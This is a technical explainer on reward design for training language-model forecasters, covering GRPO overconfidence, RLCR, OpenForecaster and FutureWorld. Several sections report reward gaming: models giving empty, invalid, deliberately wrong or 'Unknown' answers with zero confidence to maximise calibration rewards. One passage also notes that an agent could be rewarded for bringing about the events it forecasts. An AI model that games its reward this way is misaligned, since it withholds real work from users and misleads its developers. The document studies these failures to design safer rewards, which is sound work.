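The weights change as the model's forecasts change. Suppose the forecasts cluster closely around r, with a small standard deviation s. Near r, a small change in the report changes the Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − r) if the event happens and 2r if it does not. So σ₁ is about 2(1 − r)s, σ₀ is about 2rs, and the weights stand in the ratio r to 1 − r. The target becomes

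r* = rp / (rp + (1 − r)(1 − p)).

If the evidence supports 70% and the model already reports about 70%, its target is 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%. Once its forecasts cluster there, the target rises to 92.7%, and then to 96.7%. Each round multiplies the odds by 7/3, as if the model were counting the same evidence again. This illustration applies when the forecasts have a small spread. It doesn't predict how any particular run will go, because training moves in small steps instead of jumping from target to target, and a model's forecasts can be widely scattered.

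The report r drifts because, when the forecasts are close together, dividing by the standard deviation makes a rainy day's upward push and a dry day's downward push equally strong whatever r is. Without the division, the strengths of the two pushes under the Brier reward depend on r, so training settles at the true frequency. With it, the report moves toward 100% if the event happens more than half the time and toward zero if it happens less. Replacing the Brier reward with another smooth strictly proper rule does not help, because the rule's weight function multiplies both pushes equally and the division cancels it.

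With only two forecasts per question, the same thing happens however far apart they are, because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their scores. The higher forecast gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time for an event with a 70% chance. Training therefore favours the higher forecast equally whether it is 71% or 99%.

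The constant ε would limit the tilt only if it were large compared with the spread of the scores. If forecasts cluster around 70% with a standard deviation of 0.01, σ₁ is 0.006 and σ₀ is 0.014. An ε of 0.000001, the value used in the *AlphaBet* experiments below, leaves the target at 84.5%. An ε of 0.1 would lower it to about 71.5%.

This side effect is easy to miss on mathematics problems, where developers first used GRPO, because a problem with one right answer has an outcome probability of 0 or 1, and outcome weights do not change those probabilities. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that the division neither helps nor hurts on mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards, but magnifies noise when rewards are noisy and close together, as they can be in forecasting.

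### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on questions whose true probabilities they knew. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories and gave each category its own probability of a yes, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The model was a table that held, for each category, adjustable probabilities of answering 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99. They trained it with the log reward using GRPO with and without the division, RLOO, and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which learns to predict the average score instead of computing it from a group.

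Their second test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, and a published experiment in which researchers used CRISPR to turn down about 2,000 genes in human cells, one at a time. The model had to give the probability that turning down a particular gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. It was tested on genes whose silencing it had not seen in training.

| Training method | ECE, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, synthetic | AUC, CRISPR | Accuracy, synthetic | Accuracy, CRISPR |
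|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

In the synthetic test, GRPO with the division eventually answered 0.01 for every category below 50% and 0.99 for every category above it. Its ECE is what this rounding should produce, since categories above 50% average about 75%, which is 0.24 below 0.99. Accuracy hardly changed in either test, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Accuracy depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, and the forecasts drifted away from 50%.

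Bereket and Leskovec also ruled out clipping as the cause of the miscalibration. GRPO and PPO both clip their updates, which limits how much one batch can change the model. In the synthetic test, GRPO's ECE was 0.239 with no clipping, ordinary clipping and very severe clipping. The CRISPR figure for GRPO is probably worse than a careful developer would see, because its validation reward began to fall early and the comparison used a much later version of the model. Stopping earlier would have reduced the miscalibration without removing its cause.

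### Questions with several possible outcomes

*AlphaBet* extends the result to any number of outcomes. If the evidence gives outcome k the probability q(k), and σ(k) is the standard deviation of the scores when k happens, the target is proportional to q(k) / (σ(k) + ε). It equals q only if all the standard deviations are equal. The proof takes the limit of very large groups and assumes that every forecast is based on the same evidence, but real search agents may find different articles.

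The tilt sharpens the forecast, making it overconfident, if likelier outcomes have smaller standard deviations, but it can also flatten the forecast or move probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the scores have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Ignoring ε, the targets are about 38%, 46% and 15%, so the second outcome overtakes the first. Gao and colleagues found flattening in a different task, in which a model chose among four options and earned a bonus for variety. With four samples per group, dividing by the standard deviation lowered the predicted share of the best option from 0.875 to 0.686, and a trained model ended at 0.695. With six samples, the division made almost no difference.

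*AlphaBet* also tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, using both the Brier and the log reward. Within each pair of runs, only the division differed. The table gives results for 3,188 forecasts after 39 training steps. The Brier score here sums the squared errors over all options, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid answers |
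|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, and giving every option the same probability scored 0.771. Training with the log reward and the division therefore left the model worse than it started and slightly worse than uniform guessing.

The log pair gives the cleaner comparison because invalid answers account for much of the gap in the Brier pair. Each invalid answer received the worst possible score, and the run with the Brier reward and the division had 121 of them. Without them, the Brier scores in that pair would be about 0.71 and 0.67, so the gap shrinks from 0.09 to about 0.04. The gap in the log pair stays at about 0.09. The log runs also capped the loss in a way that favours rounding very small probabilities to zero, but the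 cap was the same in both runs, so it does not by itself explain the gap.

When *AlphaBet* compared only forecasts that were valid in both runs, the division still worsened the scores significantly under both rewards. Neither difference in accuracy was significant (p = 0.099 and p = 0.114). Calibration accounted for most of the decline, and in these runs the forecasts became too sharp, as in Bereket and Leskovec's tests. The significance tests cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so they do not show how much the gap would vary with repeated training.

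Dropping the division is an easy fix, but it may have side effects. In the earlier experiment by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, it reduced extreme forecasts but turned some answers into gibberish. *AlphaBet* reports no such problem, and with the Brier reward, the run without the division produced far fewer invalid answers than the run with it.

### Prizes for the best forecaster

Contest organizers often score entries with a strictly proper rule and then give a prize to whoever has the best total. A forecaster who wants the prize cares about her chance of finishing first, not her average score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and her only rival reports 90%. If she honestly reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she believes her chance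 of winning is 20%. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins whenever the event happens, and that chance rises to 80%. GRPO creates the same incentive when it compares two forecasts and divides by the standard deviation of their scores, except that the rival is another forecast from the same model.

Real contestants do this. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball results. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Sometimes, though, the best misreport is a slight change from the honest estimate rather than an extreme one. Suppose three people must estimate a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the closest estimate wins. If all three say 0.5, each has a one-in-three chance.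 If one of them instead says slightly less than 0.5, that person wins almost half the time, but saying 0 would win only a quarter of the time.

A rule that picks the winner without randomness cannot make honesty strictly best. If there is one yes-or-no event and the rivals' reports are fixed, each report a forecaster could make has one of four results: she always wins, she never wins, she wins only if the event happens, or she wins only if it doesn't. She has infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must give her exactly the same chance of winning.

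Witkowski and colleagues therefore use a lottery. With n forecasters and a strictly proper score R between 0 and 1, forecaster i wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (Rᵢ − the average score of the others).

These probabilities are never negative and add up to 1. The forecaster's report affects only Rᵢ, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her expected score, which means reporting her belief. RLOO training uses the same quantity in brackets. In the example, with R equal to 1 minus the squared error, honestly reporting 80% gives her a 50.5% chance of the prize by her own estimate, and reporting 100% lowers it to 48.5%.

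Turning scores into win probabilities by dividing each one by the sum of all the scores would remove the lottery's incentive for honesty, much as dividing scores does in GRPO. Witkowski and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes an event has a 50% chance and faces a rival who always reports 100%. She wins about 71% of the time if she reports honestly and about 74% if she reports 80%, because the sum depends on whether the event happens.

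Scaling one forecaster's score by other people's reports can cause the same problem. In another of their examples, a forecaster believes 80%, and her score is multiplied by 0.6 if the event happens but by only about 0.448 if it does not, because the reports that set the scale tend to be higher when the event happens. Her best report is 84.3%, which matches the formula for the tilted target.

The lottery keeps forecasters honest even if they think their rivals know more, and it does not require them to be risk-neutral. It assumes that they care only about winning the prize, and it requires a bounded score, which rules out the ordinary log reward. It also rewards skill only weakly. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 100 wins at most 2% of the time.

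A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of winning approaches certainty as the number of events grows. The incentive to be honest also depends on forecasters not treating news about one event as evidence about another, which is a poor assumption for elections in the same country, for example. The lotteries also add randomness, so it takes more events to tell forecasters apart. If two forecasters' average Brier rewards differ by 0.01, separating them with about 98% reliability would take some 40,000 lotteries, compared with 336 questions in the earlier example, which compared their total scores directly.

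*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) also recommends giving better forecasters a higher chance of winning instead of a guaranteed prize. It warns that if accuracy raises that chance too little, people have no reason to do better than copy the community's median forecast, and if accuracy raises it too steeply, they again have an incentive to exaggerate. Forecasters also have that incentive if being known as the best is worth more to them than the prize, especially if they enter many contests and publicize only the ones that went well.

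## Forecasting whether one's own answer is right: RLCR and OpenForecaster

When a language model answers a question and then states its confidence, it is forecasting whether its own answer is right. A contestant can misreport her forecast but cannot change whether the event happens, while the model can change the event it forecasts by giving a different answer, which would have a different probability of being right. A strictly proper score still rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but it can also reward the model for giving a worse answer.

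### Why a score alone rewards wrong answers

Let p be the chance that the chosen answer is right, r the confidence the model states, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Under the Brier reward, −(r − y)², the average reward for honest confidence (r = p) is −p(1 − p). The rain forecaster could not change that term through her report, but the model can change it by choosing another answer.

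Under the Brier reward, a good guess with a 40% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average when the model states 40% confidence. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the highest possible reward. An answer that is certain to be right also earns 0 if the model states full confidence, but on a hard question the model may not be able to find one, while it can always give a wrong answer.

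Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) showed in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a model can learn to exploit this loophole during training. They took a model that answered 63% of test questions correctly and trained it further with the Brier reward alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and an ECE of zero.

### Adding a reward for being right

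Damani and colleagues' remedy is Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which adds 1 to the reward whenever the answer is right:

reward = y − (r − y)².

A right answer given with confidence r therefore earns 1 − (1 − r)², and a wrong one earns −r². They prove that the expected reward for any given answer is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance of being right. They also prove that, among answers given with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

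The first part holds because the bonus does not depend on r. The second holds because the average bonus, p, plus the average Brier reward, −p(1 − p), equals p², which rises with p. The table compares this reward with others, assuming honest confidence throughout.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Log alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + twice Brier | Correctness + log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
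| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.50 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | −0.67 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | −0.50 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With correctness plus the log reward, an answer that is certain to be wrong has a higher expected reward than any answer with less than about a 64.8% chance of being right (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*). With correctness plus twice the Brier reward, this threshold is 50%.

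### How large the bonus has to be

Whether a reward is safe depends on how a small increase in p changes the expected reward. The rate of change equals the reward for a right answer minus the reward for a wrong one, both at confidence p. (The best confidence changes too, but near the optimum a small change in confidence has almost no effect on the expected reward.) For RLCR, the difference is 2p, which is never negative. For correctness plus log, it is 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below about 27%.

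The log reward fails because it can penalize a right answer much more than a wrong one. If a model honestly states a confidence of 1%, it loses 0.01 when the answer is wrong and 4.6 when it is right, or 3.6 after the bonus. To prevent this, the bonus must be at least as large as the largest possible gap between the two penalties. For the Brier reward, the gap at confidence p is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so RLCR's bonus of 1 is just large enough. For the log reward, the gap grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. A bonus of 5 would lower the threshold from 65% to just under 2%, but answers below that threshold would still earn less than a deliberate mistake.

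Damani and colleagues conclude that a bounded proper scoring rule can always be made safe with a large enough bonus. Tan and colleagues give a simpler test for any proper reward of this kind: at zero confidence, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. Twice the Brier reward with a bonus of 1 is bounded but fails, because at zero confidence a right answer earns −1 and a wrong one 0. The test requires a bound only on the penalty for unconfident right answers, so a reward can pass even if its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited. For example, another of their rewards gives r for a right answer and r + ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the confidence, and both are 0 at zero confidence.

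Clipping the stated confidence keeps the log reward within a fixed range, but the bonus must still be at least as large as the largest gap in log reward. With clipping at 0.1% and 99.9%, that gap is about 6.9, so a bonus of 1 is far too small. Tan and colleagues propose multiplying the log reward by about 0.19 and clipping confidence at about 0.5% and 99.5%, which makes a bonus of 1 just large enough.

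*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the RLCR reward differently, by averaging over users with different tolerances for risk. Like the umbrella client earlier, each user relies on an answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, gaining 1 − t if the answer is right and losing t if it is wrong. Averaging over all thresholds between 0 and 1, then doubling the result, gives the RLCR reward. An answer with zero confidence earns nothing because nobody relies on it. An answer honestly given 40% confidence earns a positive amount, on average, from every user whose threshold is below 40%.

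### What RLCR training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence score. One version trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. Another version trained on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers.

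| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR greatly improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On mathematics, though, it only matched a second model trained to judge the first one's answers. Its main advantage there is needing one model instead of two. A short round of supervised training before RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics to 0.08.

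The model trained only on correctness was not rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. On HotpotQA its stated confidence was almost always between 90% and 100%, and was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50, against 0.69 for RLCR). Prompting it to analyse its uncertainty beforehand lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward, not the extra reasoning.

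The gains were smaller elsewhere. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for training on correctness alone. On six datasets unlike the training data, the RLCR model trained on HotpotQA averaged an ECE of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the correctness-only model. An ECE of 0.21 is still a large error for anyone relying on the stated confidence.

### When models learn to answer wrongly

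A reward that favours wrong answers does not always produce them, but it did in a task built by Damani and colleagues. The model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. Trained with RLCR, the model predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. Trained with a reward of correctness plus the log score, it gave the invalid answer almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

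On HotpotQA, however, the same log-based reward gave 59.5% accuracy, only slightly below RLCR's 62.1%, and the team saw no sign of deliberate mistakes. They suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. But every test question came with both relevant paragraphs, so deliberate mistakes on the hardest training questions might not have shown up.

Tan and colleagues looked at easy and hard questions separately. They trained the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on a similar version of HotpotQA with paragraphs removed. The table shows its accuracy.

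| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The accuracy losses are consistent with the thresholds. The reward with the higher threshold reduced accuracy more, and both unsafe rewards reduced it proportionally more on hard questions, where an honest attempt is most likely to fall below the threshold. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

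Results on mathematics were less consistent. Both unsafe rewards drove accuracy to almost zero on DeepMath-103K. On the hardest BigMath problems, accuracy fell only from 32.3% to 31.9% with twice the Brier reward and to 27.5% with the log reward, although the average chance of a correct answer was well below both thresholds. The calculation shows which answers earn the most reward, but not whether a particular training run will find them, and Tan and colleagues leave that question open. The absence of deliberate mistakes in one run therefore gives a developer little assurance that the next run will also avoid them.

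### Training only the confidence

A developer can also use the log reward safely by preventing it from influencing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B with a clipped log reward and no bonus for correctness. A model that also chose its answer could maximize this kind of reward by giving one that was sure to be wrong. But their model generated its answer first, and the training program then treated that answer as part of the question. Only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10, counted as the model's action. Fixing the answer also fixes p, so the model, like the rain forecaster, can't change the probability it is forecasting.

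On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in each of four other models, even though training the confidence could have affected the answers, since the same parameters produce both. The improvement in calibration carried over to medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115, but not to common-sense questions, where ECE stayed near 0.29.

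The drawback is that the model does not learn to give better answers. Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on their correctness-trained model, applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and confidence. Accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08, but the AUC was just 0.53, so the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### OpenForecaster and the weak incentive on hard questions

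A forecaster must also choose its own answer when a question has no fixed list of outcomes. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a model called OpenForecaster on such questions, including who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. The model names a person, place or organisation and gives the probability that this answer is right.

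To make the training set, the team used one language model to write about 745,000 questions from 248,000 news articles, and another to discard unclear ones and pick the best from each article. More than 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer, so the second model rewrote questions to remove such clues. After further filtering, 52,183 questions remained. A model trained on unfiltered questions became worse at forecasting.

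Chandak and colleagues score a right answer at 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one at −r², where r is the probability the model gives its answer. They call this the Brier score, but it is identical to the RLCR reward. They derive it by applying the Brier rule to every possible answer, assuming the model gives zero probability to all answers except its own, and then adding 1. Their "Brier score only" reward therefore already includes a bonus for being right.

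They compared three rewards, using 207 questions from July 2025 to check the results:

- Accuracy alone left the model so overconfident that its average score was negative, worse than stating zero confidence every time.
- The RLCR reward improved both accuracy and the score, but the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples.
- Accuracy plus the RLCR reward cut such answers to about 4%. It raised accuracy further and matched the RLCR reward's score.

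Chandak and colleagues attribute the "Unknown" answers to the low reward for a right answer given with low confidence, which discourages exploration. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports that confidence honestly, the expected RLCR reward is p², which rises slowly when p is small. Raising p from 80% to 85% adds 0.083 to the expected reward, but going from 5% to 10% adds only 0.0075. The extra accuracy term keeps honest confidence optimal and changes the expected reward to p + p², so going from 5% to 10% adds 0.0575, nearly eight times as much as before.

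The weak incentive is also hard to detect because outcomes are noisy. An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025 more than "Unknown" on average. By the two-standard-error test used earlier, it would take about 300 such guesses to show that guessing is better, or about 80 with the accuracy term.

Overconfidence can make guessing worse than answering "Unknown". A model that states confidence r in an answer with chance p of being right scores r(2p − r) on average, which is negative once r is more than twice p. If the model gives 15% to an answer that has a 5% chance, it loses 0.0075 on average. With the extra accuracy term, guessing on that answer still gets a higher reward than "Unknown" unless the stated confidence is above about 28%. This may have mattered in practice, because the untrained Qwen3-8B was overconfident. In one of the team's comparisons, it answered 19.3% of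 questions correctly but had an average score of −0.009, whereas a calibrated model with that accuracy would have scored at least 0.037. Saying "Unknown" would then have been an easier way to raise the reward than learning to state low probabilities accurately.

The final 8-billion-parameter model was trained with the combined reward, and also on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Those questions used the ordinary Brier reward without a bonus, which is safe because the model only gives the probability of yes and has no answer to choose. On 302 new questions from May to August 2025, the model was right 33% of the time and had a better score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B. In one example of what the reward taught it, the model was asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff. It was wrong at all three checkpoints shown in the paper, but its confidence fell from 85% to 60% and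 then 30%.

Letting a model give several answers can also strengthen the incentive. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to sets of answers, each with its own confidence. The reward adds 1 for every right answer but averages the Brier penalties. In a set of three, an answer with probability p of being right and an honestly stated confidence contributes (2p + p²)/3 on average, which rises steadily even when p is close to zero. On a medical dataset where several diagnoses could be right, sets of three contained 0.77 right answers on average, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But the first diagnosis in the set was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

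Forecasters trained on such questions can remain overconfident. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a different 8-billion-parameter forecaster on Chandak and colleagues' test questions. When the model gave its answer about a 93% chance of being right, it was right 70% of the time, and when it gave about 75%, it was right 44% of the time. They also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether its answer was right. The classifier separated right from wrong answers about as well as the stated confidence did (AUC 0.756 against 0.758), but it was better calibrated (ECE 0.044 against 0.093). The model's internal activity therefore contained enough information for a better-calibrated forecast. However, the classifier learned its calibration from the outcomes of other questions, so this result does not show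 that the model held a more accurate belief and misreported it.

### Stakes outside the score

RLCR's bonus depends on the outcome but not on the stated confidence. People often have similar stakes in the events they forecast. A farmer asked about rain has crops in the field, and an employee asked whether a project will finish on time may get a bonus if it does. If a person dislikes risk, such stakes can change which probability is best for them to report.

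Risk aversion distorts reports even without an outside stake. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 30%, and her client pays her $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between report and outcome. An honest report earns her $91 if it stays dry and $51 if it rains. If an extra dollar is worth more to her when she has less, she will report a higher chance of rain, giving up some money if it stays dry to get more if it rains. If she values each sum at its square root and has no other money, her best report is about 35%. Her report shifts as it would if the two outcomes were weighted unequally, each by the value to her of an extra dollar under that outcome.

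Now suppose she also receives $300 if it rains. That makes her richer when it rains, so an extra dollar matters more to her when it stays dry, and her best report falls to about 19%. She is using the forecast as insurance, and a client who believed it would think rain much less likely than she does.

If a forecaster can also place bets, her report may not depend on her belief. When she can bet as much as she likes on rain at odds that imply a 40% chance, she can move money between rainy and dry days at those odds. She then does best to maximize the average of her two possible payments, with the payment for rain weighted 40% and the payment for no rain weighted 60%. Under a strictly proper rule, she does that by reporting 40%, whatever she believes, and she can use the bet to act on her own opinion.

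Armantier and Treich (2013), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, studied these problems with theory and an experiment. They examined what happens when the payments grow, when the forecaster has a financial stake in the event, and when she can hedge by taking another action. Their theory covers every proper scoring rule and every risk-averse forecaster, so switching to another proper rule does not avoid the problem. They found complex distortions in reported beliefs and doubt that proper scoring rules reliably recover people's beliefs in ordinary economic settings. Larger payments are an unreliable remedy because they give people more reason to think carefully but also put more money at risk.

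A learner that maximises its expected reward has no such reason to insure itself, because an extra unit of reward counts the same whether it has already earned a lot or a little. If it receives an additional reward B whenever the event happens, its best report is still p, however large B is, as with the rainy-day bonus described earlier. In GRPO, B cancels within each group, because every forecast on the same question receives the same B and training subtracts the group's average reward.

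The argument holds only if the training program adds the stake to the score and uses the total unchanged. If the stake is 2 and the program caps the total reward at 1, every forecast earns exactly 1 when the event happens. The forecast then affects the reward only when the event doesn't happen, so the best forecast is 0%.

It also requires that the learner have no influence on the event. If the learner can make the event more likely, a stake of B on it leaves the best forecast equal to p but gives the learner a reason to raise p. RLCR uses this effect deliberately by rewarding the model for finding answers that are more likely to be right. The same reward could encourage an agent to bring about other events it has a stake in, even while it forecasts them honestly.

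## Rewards that arrive after the event: FutureWorld

RLCR training can score each answer immediately because the dataset already contains the correct one. FutureWorld, a training environment released in April 2026, uses forecasts of events that have not happened yet, so it stores each forecast and fills in the reward a day later. The delay itself does not change which forecast has the highest expected reward, but missing outcomes can. In one five-day check, FutureWorld could not retrieve about 36% of outcomes on schedule.

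### One question through the daily cycle

FutureWorld gathers about 2,000 questions a day from public websites and keeps 500, chosen to balance the subjects. One question in its benchmark is whether Donald Trump will visit North Korea by April 30. Suppose a question like this enters the training batch on April 29.

At 20:00 that evening the agent makes four separate attempts at the question. In each, it runs at least one web search and then states a probability. The four probabilities might be 1%, 3%, 5% and 15%. The program saves each attempt, including the searches and the reasoning. At 20:30 the next evening, a resolver built for the website that supplied the question looks up the outcome. If there was no visit, the Brier rewards are −0.0001, −0.0009, −0.0025 and −0.0225. A GRPO update then makes the first three attempts more likely and the fourth less likely. The search queries are part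 of each attempt, so training can also change how the agent searches.

FutureWorld ran this cycle for eight days on three small open-weight models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. At 500 questions a day, with 64% of outcomes retrieved, each model would have learned from about 2,600 outcomes. FutureWorld then tested the starting model and all eight daily versions on the same day with the same 500 questions, so neither easier questions nor fresher news can explain the differences. Accuracy generally rose over the eight days, the Brier score improved and ECE fell gradually. All three models also improved on a separate benchmark that included multiple-choice and numerical questions, which they had not trained on.

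It is less clear what the models learned. The agents could read prediction markets and betting odds during their searches, so some of the gain may come from finding and copying other people's forecasts. Some may also come from learning to give a valid probability, since an attempt without one earns −1, the worst possible reward. The developers also cite the original version of GRPO, which divides scores by their standard deviation. If they kept that step, the tilt it causes applies here too, although the falling ECE suggests it did little harm in eight days.

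### What waiting costs

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p, reports r tonight and receives S(r, y) tomorrow has an expected score of pS(r, 1) + (1 − p)S(r, 0), the same as if the reward were immediate. Overnight news may change her mind, but not which report was best given the evidence she had. Even if she values later rewards less, a fixed delay shrinks both terms by the same factor, so the best report stays the same. The delay can change the best report only if its length depends on the outcome, as it does for questions that can resolve early.

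Waiting for outcomes affects training because the model that receives the update may no longer be the one that made the forecast. In FutureWorld, the agent forecasts each new batch half an hour before the previous batch's outcomes arrive. By the time the new batch's outcomes arrive, the model has been updated again.

Training on stored forecasts can reinforce reports that the model should be abandoning. In the earlier rain example, the true frequency is 30%, and the model reports 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally often. A report of 0.5 scores 0.02 above average, so training makes it more likely. Suppose that before this update happens, the model learns to report 0.3 in 85% of attempts and each of the others in 5%. A report of 0.5 now scores 0.028 below the model's average, but training on the stored forecasts still makes it more likely. The update reinforces 0.3 most strongly, and that is still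 the best report.

The usual correction multiplies each stored forecast's contribution by the ratio of the current model's probability of producing it to the old model's. In the example, the report of 0.3 would count 3.4 times and the others 0.2 times each. This makes the average update correct again, but the update becomes noisy when the two models differ a lot, and the caps that trainers put on the ratio bring back some of the error. The problem is probably small when one day separates the forecast from the update, but in a system that trains daily, the forecast for a 90-day question would come from a model 90 rounds out of date.

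A forecaster also learns little from slow questions because they allow few rounds. FutureWorld's questions cover only the next day, which gave it eight rounds in eight days. If they had taken 90 days to resolve, the experiment would have ended long before the first reward arrived. A developer can avoid the wait by scoring the research process against a rubric as soon as the forecast is made. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes such rewards as timely and notes that outcomes can reward a lucky guess. But a rubric score is not a scoring rule for the probability, so strict propriety does not determine which probability gets the highest rubric score.

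### Saving the evidence while the question is open

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, avoid outdated forecasts by splitting the agent in two. In their system, EvoForesight, one part searches the web while the question is open, and the program saves what it finds. The other part forecasts from the saved evidence, and reinforcement learning changes only that part. Once the question resolves, the current model can make new forecasts from evidence that predates the answer. This training raised accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 1.3 percentage points for each of two models.

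However, the basic reward that Chen and colleagues define is not strictly proper. It is 1 if the outcome to which the model assigns the highest probability comes true and 0 otherwise, so on a yes-or-no question, reports of 51% and 99% earn the same reward.

The searching part instead improves through written lessons, which a judge extracts from past records without seeing the outcomes. This kind of self-revision therefore does not have to wait for questions to resolve. With lessons from 262 records, the system's Brier score fell from 0.135 to 0.122, and most of the improvement came from the first 88 records. Training the forecasting part still requires outcomes, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that questions that take months to resolve make each round slow and costly.

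### Replaying past events

Training on events that have already happened removes the wait for rewards. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel et al., January 2026) trained a model on predictions dated from July 2024 to January 2025. It generated each question from news articles published before a cutoff date, hid all later news from the model, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash as a separate resolver. The current model gets its reward as soon as it makes a forecast, so training does not rely on forecasts from older versions, and one run can cover seven months of events. On 500 later questions built the same way, the Brier score fell from 0.243 to 0.198 and ECE from 0.173 to 0.060.

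Replay also makes it practical to use questions that take a long time to resolve. In their later comparison of five scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues used the same method on questions that took 7 to 90 days. The disadvantage is that the answers already exist and can leak to the forecaster. Xu and colleagues call this feature leakage when the evidence contains later information, and parametric leakage when the model saw the outcome in its original training data.

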